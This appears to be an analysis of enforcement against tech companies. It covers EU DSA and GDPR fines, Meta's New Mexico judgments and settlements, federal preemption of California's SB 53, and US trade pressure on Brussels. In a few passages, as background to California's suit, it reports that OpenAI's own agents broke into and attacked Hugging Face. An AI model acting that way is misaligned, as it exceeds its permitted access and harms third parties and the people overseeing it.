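Most proceedings under the Digital Services Act have not produced a fine. The Commission has opened more than a dozen and made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 instances, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Dividing the three companies fined by the 20 findings would not give a success rate, because one company can receive several findings and many cases are still open. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that its aim is to improve platforms, not to impose fines for their own sake.

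Meta paid nothing in a European Commission case that ended on 30 November 2026, although DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* puts the maximum fine at more than €12 billion. Facebook and Instagram users had to click 11 to 20 times to report illegal content, and they could not explain why they were appealing against a moderation decision. Meta promised to cut the clicks to two and add a text box, and the Commission made the promises binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The Commission had opened proceedings 31 months earlier.

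The threat of a fine may well have persuaded Meta to make these changes, and users probably gain more from them than from a payment to the EU budget. But nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether Meta would have promised less under a cap of 3 percent. The Commission could also still fine Meta. *Meta faces fines* (2026) reports that three days later the Commission issued preliminary findings over scam advertisements, in an investigation that also began in April 2024.

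After the Commission imposes a fine, the money may not arrive for years. In EU competition cases, a company can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while its court challenge continues. Court challenges are slow. Zalando and Amazon both sued after the Commission classed them as very large platforms in April 2023. They lost in the General Court, but their appeals were still pending in October 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

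### Fines by national data protection authorities

National authorities enforce the GDPR, so their fines are weak evidence of how the Commission will behave, but they include the largest privacy fines in Europe. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many American companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1 percent of Meta's 2022 revenue and a little over a quarter of the GDPR's 4 percent cap. Two years later the same authority fined TikTok €530 million, mainly over transfers of data to China. Both companies challenged the decisions in court.

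Only one of the well-known European fines concerns a frontier AI developer. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said this was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026, which would mean OpenAI owes nothing. The case does not test the AI Act, but it suggests that even a modest fine on a developer can be overturned.

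### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

New Mexico sued Meta in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of the 29 statements in dispute had misled the public about privacy, hate speech and other matters. It then multiplied the number of these statements by their potential audience in the state (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). The result was 43,899,725 violations (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would be almost $219.5 billion.

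Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $575 per violation, or about $25.2 billion in total, according to KultureGeek's *Les 25 milliards contre Meta testent les limites du calcul par violation*. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta wanted no more than $3.45 billion. The penalty is 11.5 percent of the maximum but about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta can afford it, since the sum is less than half of the company's profit for January to September 2026, according to Teleamazonas' *El año negro de Meta* (2026).

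The violation count is the weakest part of the judgment. It averages 1.7 million violations per statement in a state that had 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million inhabitants in 2020. It appears to include people who did not use Facebook and to count many residents up to 26 times. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Reuters that an appeal would most likely depend on whether a violation counts without proof that anyone saw the statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected "a lot of duplicative counting". Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was more cautious, noting that the size of the award alone does not make it unlawful, since the statute allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

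If the court had counted each active user as one violation, much as California's Supreme Court did with encyclopaedia buyers, the same $575 per violation would have come to $805 million, about 3 percent of the judgment.

Attorney General Raúl Torrez expects an appeal to take three or four years. Interest of 15 percent a year would add $11 billion to $15 billion over that time if the judgment survives. That gives Meta a strong reason to settle, though a smaller count would also reduce the interest.

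The penalty came without an order to change anything. Hendricks reports that the judge postponed his decision on an injunction, while KultureGeek reports that he refused one because the proposed obligations were too vague and too loosely tied to the statements at trial. If KultureGeek is right, California should draft its requests against OpenAI carefully.

New Mexico won a second case against Meta in 2026, over child safety. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the full $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. The state, statute and defendant were the same in both cases, but the privacy penalty was 67 times as large because the jury in the privacy case counted 585 times as many violations.

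In the second phase of the child-safety case, a judge found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million over five years to address the harm, according to Source NM's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). He also concluded that the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm, as Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the nuisance ruling. California is also making a public nuisance claim against OpenAI, and Section 230 should be less of an obstacle there because OpenAI's own agents, not its users, broke into Hugging Face.

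### What companies agree to pay

In August 2026, 46 other states and two territories accepted a combined $459.3 million over Cambridge Analytica, according to *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026). New Mexico's judgment is 55 times that sum. The other states avoided the risk of a trial and an appeal but gave up future claims over the scandal, including claims based on facts they did not yet know.

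That deal was part of a larger settlement over children's use of Facebook and Instagram. Twenty-nine states had sued in 2023, and Meta settled in the second week of the trial, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. SABC News' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms* reports that Meta had put the states' demands at up to $1.4 trillion, while the states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion. The settlement is about 8 percent of the possible penalty by the states' estimate and about 1 percent by Meta's. Neither percentage indicates how strong the case was, because the parties settled before it was decided.

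The payments run over ten years, and part of the money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar rules, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, so each year's payment would be less than 1 percent of that year's revenue. Meta's shares rose by more than 2 percent on the day of the settlement announcement, and by 2 percent after the New Mexico judgment, according to KRWG's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but neither announcement seems to have caused a loss that might deter a company more than the penalty itself.

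The settlement also requires Meta to accept an independent auditor who can report directly to the attorneys general. A state may therefore be able to negotiate an audit even if its frontier AI law, like California's, does not require one. Another term bars Meta from making misleading claims about its safety features. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* points out that attorneys general can enforce this term directly, without proving a new breach of consumer law. If an AI developer made a similar promise, a state would avoid much of the argument over whether a safety claim was deceptive.

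Texas has settled for large sums on its own. Meta agreed in July 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years for using facial recognition on users' photos without consent, and Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion over location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. The Texas law on biometric data allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Neither case reached a verdict, so no court decided how many violations there were.

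California's privacy settlements have been much smaller. Google paid $93 million in 2023 to settle claims, brought partly under the state's Unfair Competition Law, that it had misled users about location tracking. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, which allows penalties of $2,500 per violation and $7,500 per intentional violation, the attorney general settled with the cosmetics retailer Sephora for $1.2 million in 2022 and with the health website Healthline for $1.55 million in 2025. California has more residents than Texas, so population does not explain the difference. The laws differ, and the strength of the evidence or each state's willingness to go to trial may also have differed.

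### Do the maximums predict the outcome?

The months in the table start from the opening of formal proceedings in Europe or the filing of a lawsuit in the United States, so they exclude earlier investigations. Revenue percentages are based on the whole group's revenue for one year.

| Case | Legal maximum | Imposed or agreed | Share of maximum or revenue | Months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
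| Commission: X, 2025 | 6% of turnover | €120 million | Unknown | 24 | X went to court |
| Commission: Temu, 2026 | 6% of turnover | €200 million | About 7% of maximum, 0.4% of revenue | About 19 | Payment not confirmed |
| Commission: AliExpress, 2026 | 6% of turnover | €550 million | About 8% of maximum, 0.5% of revenue | 28 | Payment not confirmed |
| Commission: Meta's reporting tools, 2026 | Over €12 billion | Nothing | 0 | 31 | Binding commitments |
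| Ireland: Meta, 2023 | 4% of turnover | €1.2 billion | Over 25% of maximum, 1% of revenue | 33 | Meta went to court |
| Ireland: TikTok, 2025 | 4% of turnover | €530 million | Unknown | 44 | TikTok went to court |
| Italy: OpenAI, 2024 | 4% of turnover or €20 million | €15 million | Unknown | 21 | Court reportedly annulled it |
| Texas: Meta, 2024 | $25,000 per violation | $1.4 billion | 1% of revenue | 29 | Settlement, paid over five years |
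| Texas: Google, 2025 | $25,000 per violation (biometric data) | $1.375 billion | 0.4% of revenue | About 40 | Settlement |
| California: Google, 2023 | $2,500 per violation | $93 million | 0.03% of revenue | Sued and settled together | Settlement |
| New Mexico: Meta, privacy, 2026 | $219.5 billion | $25.2 billion | 11.5% of maximum, 12.5% of revenue | About 60 | Appeal expected |
| New Mexico: Meta, child safety, 2026 | $375 million | $375 million, plus $567 million for nuisance | 100% of maximum, 0.2% of revenue | 27 to the verdict | Appeal planned |
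| 47 states: Meta, child safety, 2026 | About $200 billion (states' figure) | Up to $16.7 billion | About 8% of maximum and of revenue | 34 | Settlement over ten years |

A higher percentage cap has not meant a higher fine. The GDPR's cap is lower than the Digital Services Act's, yet Ireland's fine on Meta is more than twice the Commission's largest fine on a platform. It is also a larger share of revenue than the fine on either marketplace. On this evidence, the AI Act's 3 percent cap is not a good estimate of what the Commission will fine a developer.

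The states' small penalties per violation can add up to billions on paper. New Mexico's total reached $25 billion at $575 per violation. Johnson & Johnson's $302 million penalty is a safer guide to what courts will uphold, because it survived every appeal. The Texas settlements suggest that a company may agree to pay more than $1 billion rather than risk a court's count of its violations.

Such totals may not carry over to SB 53, because they depend on an audience of millions and a missing safety framework has no audience. The New Mexico method would suit California's case against OpenAI much better, since part of that case is about safety claims made to the public.

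These are also unusually prominent cases. Meta accounts for six of the 13 rows, and states rarely announce investigations in which they find no violation. The typical penalty is probably closer to Sephora's than to Meta's.

### Which enforcer is faster?

The Commission took between 19 and 31 months to decide its four platform cases after opening them. The state cases took between 27 months and about five years. The Commission therefore reached a first decision somewhat faster, but that decision may only start the litigation, whereas a state that wins at trial has already convinced a court. Settlements avoid further litigation because the company gives up its appeal.

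Rodrigo Cetina, a law professor in Barcelona, told Teleamazonas that New Mexico's privacy case was slow partly because the state negotiated with Meta for a long time. Preparing evidence of 43 million violations must also have taken a long time. The state had also waited three years after the scandal broke to sue, whereas California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

If California's case takes as long as New Mexico's two did, a first judgment would come between early 2029 and late 2031, with appeals after that. If the Commission opened formal proceedings against OpenAI in January 2027 and kept to its usual pace, it would decide between August 2028 and August 2029. By then, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face will almost certainly have been replaced several times.

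## What could keep either enforcer from using its powers?

Congress could end the penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act with a single statute. It had not done so by early December 2026, and the Democrats' victory in the November elections makes a complete override less likely. No foreign government can take away the European Commission's power to fine, but the United States can retaliate if the Commission uses it. The Commission also has its own reasons to hold back.

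### The executive order against state AI laws

An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to bar states with those laws from part of a $42 billion broadband programme.

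Federal agencies also had to consider tying other grants to a state's binding promise not to enforce such laws while it received the money. That promise would stop an attorney general more directly than a lawsuit. But it is unclear whether a governor could make it on behalf of a separately elected attorney general.

The order singles out only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could still end up on the list, because the list must include laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

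A state may weaken its AI law without first losing in court. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a version that dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change.

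In February 2026, before Utah had a frontier AI law to challenge, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting senator in a primary and plans to bring the bill back. Federal pressure thus blocked the bill, at least for a year, in a state run by the president's party. Illinois, run by Democrats, adopted its law five months later.

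Two federal agencies also have a role under the order. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. The order asked the FTC to address laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, which SB 53 does not do. The order's plan for the Federal Communications Commission is more relevant to SB 53, because that agency is to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. However, the agency regulates communications, so its power over AI developers is doubtful.

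In October the Justice Department merged its AI task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the old group's open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the new group's main purpose as coordinating enforcement and fighting misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals. Suing US states is now one of its many tasks, though it also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI. No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known by early December.

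### What would a federal override remove?

Congress, unlike the president, can override state AI laws by passing a valid statute that conflicts with them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court.

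In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill without the three-year limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting (Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

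| State power | Likely effect of the July text |
|---|---|
| Penalties for failing to publish a framework or report an incident | Ends, unless "new" spares laws already in force |
| Penalties for breaking a published framework | Disputed |
| Penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk | Disputed |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Ends, with the same doubt about "new" |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Probably survives |
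| General consumer protection and public nuisance law | Survives |

California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new", because developers were already subject to them before Congress acted. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary both suggest otherwise, but a court might go by the wording of the text rather than what the sponsors meant.

The penalty for breaking a published framework might survive the bill, because the bill covers disclosure, audits and reporting, while a developer that skips a promised safety test has broken a promise about its conduct. The developer would answer that the bill covers any obligation "with respect to" those areas, and that the framework exists only because a state required its publication.

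California's suit against OpenAI should survive the bill, which preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. OpenAI could still challenge the remedy. If a judge ordered outside audits of its testing, OpenAI could argue that this was a state "order" about auditing, and California would reply that the judge was applying a general law. The bill would probably stop California from treating a breach of SB 53's reporting rules as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

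In return, the bill would let state attorneys general who opt in sue for injunctions, which SB 53 does not offer, and for federal penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 53, the bill expressly counts each day as a separate violation. However, if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal one ended. An administration that disliked a state's case could therefore stall it by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

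### The bill after the elections

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in January, and Trahan is preparing a new version that Obernolte has not yet endorsed.

The new version would let a state law stand if it protects the public more than the federal one does, and override it if it protects less. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan has released only an outline, so it is unclear who would compare the laws, or how. If a court compared them rule by rule, a shorter federal deadline for incident reports might override California's 15-day deadline but leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place.

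Republicans cannot pass a full override of state AI laws through a Democratic House. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. A deal is still possible, because both parties may want federal safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

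The industry's main argument for a federal override of state AI laws is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, also argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. This is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, even if it holds for state AI laws in general, because the two laws have nearly the same requirements and their penalties mainly concern companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

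The states have pushed back. In September, 26 attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, asked Congress for federal safety testing and a government-led response to AI incidents. They also asked for a ban on overriding state laws and full authority to enforce the federal rules themselves, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026). Of the 24 states whose attorneys general signed the letter, only Oklahoma had a Republican in the post, so nearly all of the 15 Republicans who had written to OpenAI in August did not sign.

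Some defenders of state power would give up the laws at issue here. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia would likewise leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. If Congress divided authority this way, it could protect state laws on chatbots and deepfakes and still end SB 53's penalties.

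### Can a state force a developer to disclose its risks?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the US Supreme Court allowed states to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Courts apply a much stricter test when a law makes a company express a view on a disputed subject.

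California has already lost a case of this kind. A 2022 law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general how they defined hate speech, disinformation and similar categories. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that the reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce those requirements.

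A developer could make a similar argument about SB 53, which makes companies publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities even though experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. California would answer that developers choose their own thresholds and need not endorse the state's opinion. The requirement to report incidents is easier to defend, since the reports mostly describe what happened and go to an agency that keeps them confidential.

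A ruling against the disclosure duties would hardly affect the case against OpenAI, which concerns how the company ran its tests and what it told the public. The First Amendment does not protect a company that misleads its customers. A defeat in California also would not bind New York, whose federal cases go to a different appeals court.

The executive order also claims that state AI laws regulate business beyond state borders. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork from animals raised mostly in other states (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). SB 53 applies the same rules to developers in Texas and San Francisco.

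### Who controls the attorneys general?

Voters elect the attorneys general of California and New York, so neither a governor nor the president can dismiss them over a case. But a new attorney general can drop a predecessor's case. California's next term runs from January 2027 to January 2031, and the case against OpenAI could easily last longer.

The November election did not slow the attorneys general of California or New York. California's Rob Bonta sued OpenAI 13 days later, and Letitia James announced New York's AI unit the day after that. Both are Democrats, and their party also won the attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which may make joint investigations with California and New York easier. California's new governor, who takes office in January, cannot direct the lawsuit but will propose the budget for the department that runs it.

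### American pressure on Brussels

The US government can respond to a European fine with tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it retaliate against foreign rules it considers unfair to American companies, and most frontier developers are American.

Trade concerns delayed a Commission decision in one documented case. In early September 2025, the Commission was about to fine Google over its online advertising business. According to press reports at the time, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič objected because the EU was waiting for the United States to lower its tariffs on European cars. A commissioner with no responsibility for the case was therefore able to hold it up, although the Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Outsiders cannot tell whether trade concerns also affected the amount.

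The US government has since added other kinds of pressure. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X, the US barred former commissioner Thierry Breton and four European campaigners from entering the country. US trade officials also threatened to restrict European service companies, naming Mistral among them. Soares reports that when the Commission decided in 2026 to fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

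The Commission has responded to American pressure by saying publicly that its rules are not negotiable. President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2025 that Europe sets its own digital rules. The fines that followed support her claim, at least for older laws. But the Commission can leave the AI Act unchanged and still enforce it less strictly, by opening fewer cases or waiting until a trade negotiation is over. An investigation that never begins leaves no public trace, so the known cases probably understate the effect of American pressure.

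### The Commission's own reasons to wait

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" impose a fine, so it does not have to, even when a breach is proven. The Act also does not require the AI Office to open a case when it receives a complaint. The European Parliament can question the commissioners and, with a two-thirds majority, dismiss all of them together, but dismissal is far too drastic a remedy for one neglected case.

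The 27 commissioners normally decide on large fines together. EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments, but they must also weigh trade, industry and foreign policy. The AI Office has a similar conflict on a smaller scale, because it both supervises developers and promotes the use of AI. The Commission wants to help finance European "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, and a heavy fine on a European developer could work against that policy. The dual role may also help officials judge what a developer could reasonably have done, because they know the industry. An attorney general has no duty to promote AI, although California's budget depends heavily on taxes from its technology industry.

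### Providers with little presence in Europe

The Commission may be unable to collect a fine from a provider with no money or property in the EU. Courts in EU countries enforce the Commission's fines, but American courts generally do not collect other governments' penalties.

European data protection authorities have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company without an office in the EU. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024, but the company disputed that European law applied to it.

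The AI Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they put a model on the market. The representative must keep documents and cooperate with the AI Office, which gives the office a contact in the EU, but any fine falls on the provider. The Commission can still order the model off the market, which works if European customers reach it through a cloud service or an app. Such an order works poorly when anyone can download the model's weights, as with several Chinese models, because existing copies remain usable.

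This is a smaller problem for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have European subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe.

### How long would each limit last?

A federal law overriding SB 53 could end its penalties as soon as it took effect, even in pending cases, unless Congress exempted those cases. California's legislature could not restore the penalties. If a later Congress repealed the override, SB 53 should apply again without a new vote in California, but the state might be unable to penalise what developers had done in the meantime. A Supreme Court ruling against SB 53 on First Amendment grounds could last longer, because Congress cannot reverse it with an ordinary statute. California could still write a narrower law.

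American pressure does not change the Commission's legal powers. If a breach ended in September 2026, for example, the Commission would have until September 2031 to impose a fine, more than two years after Trump's term ends in January 2029. A fast-growing developer might face a higher maximum fine by then. In the meantime, the developer could keep releasing models without changing the practice that led to the breach.
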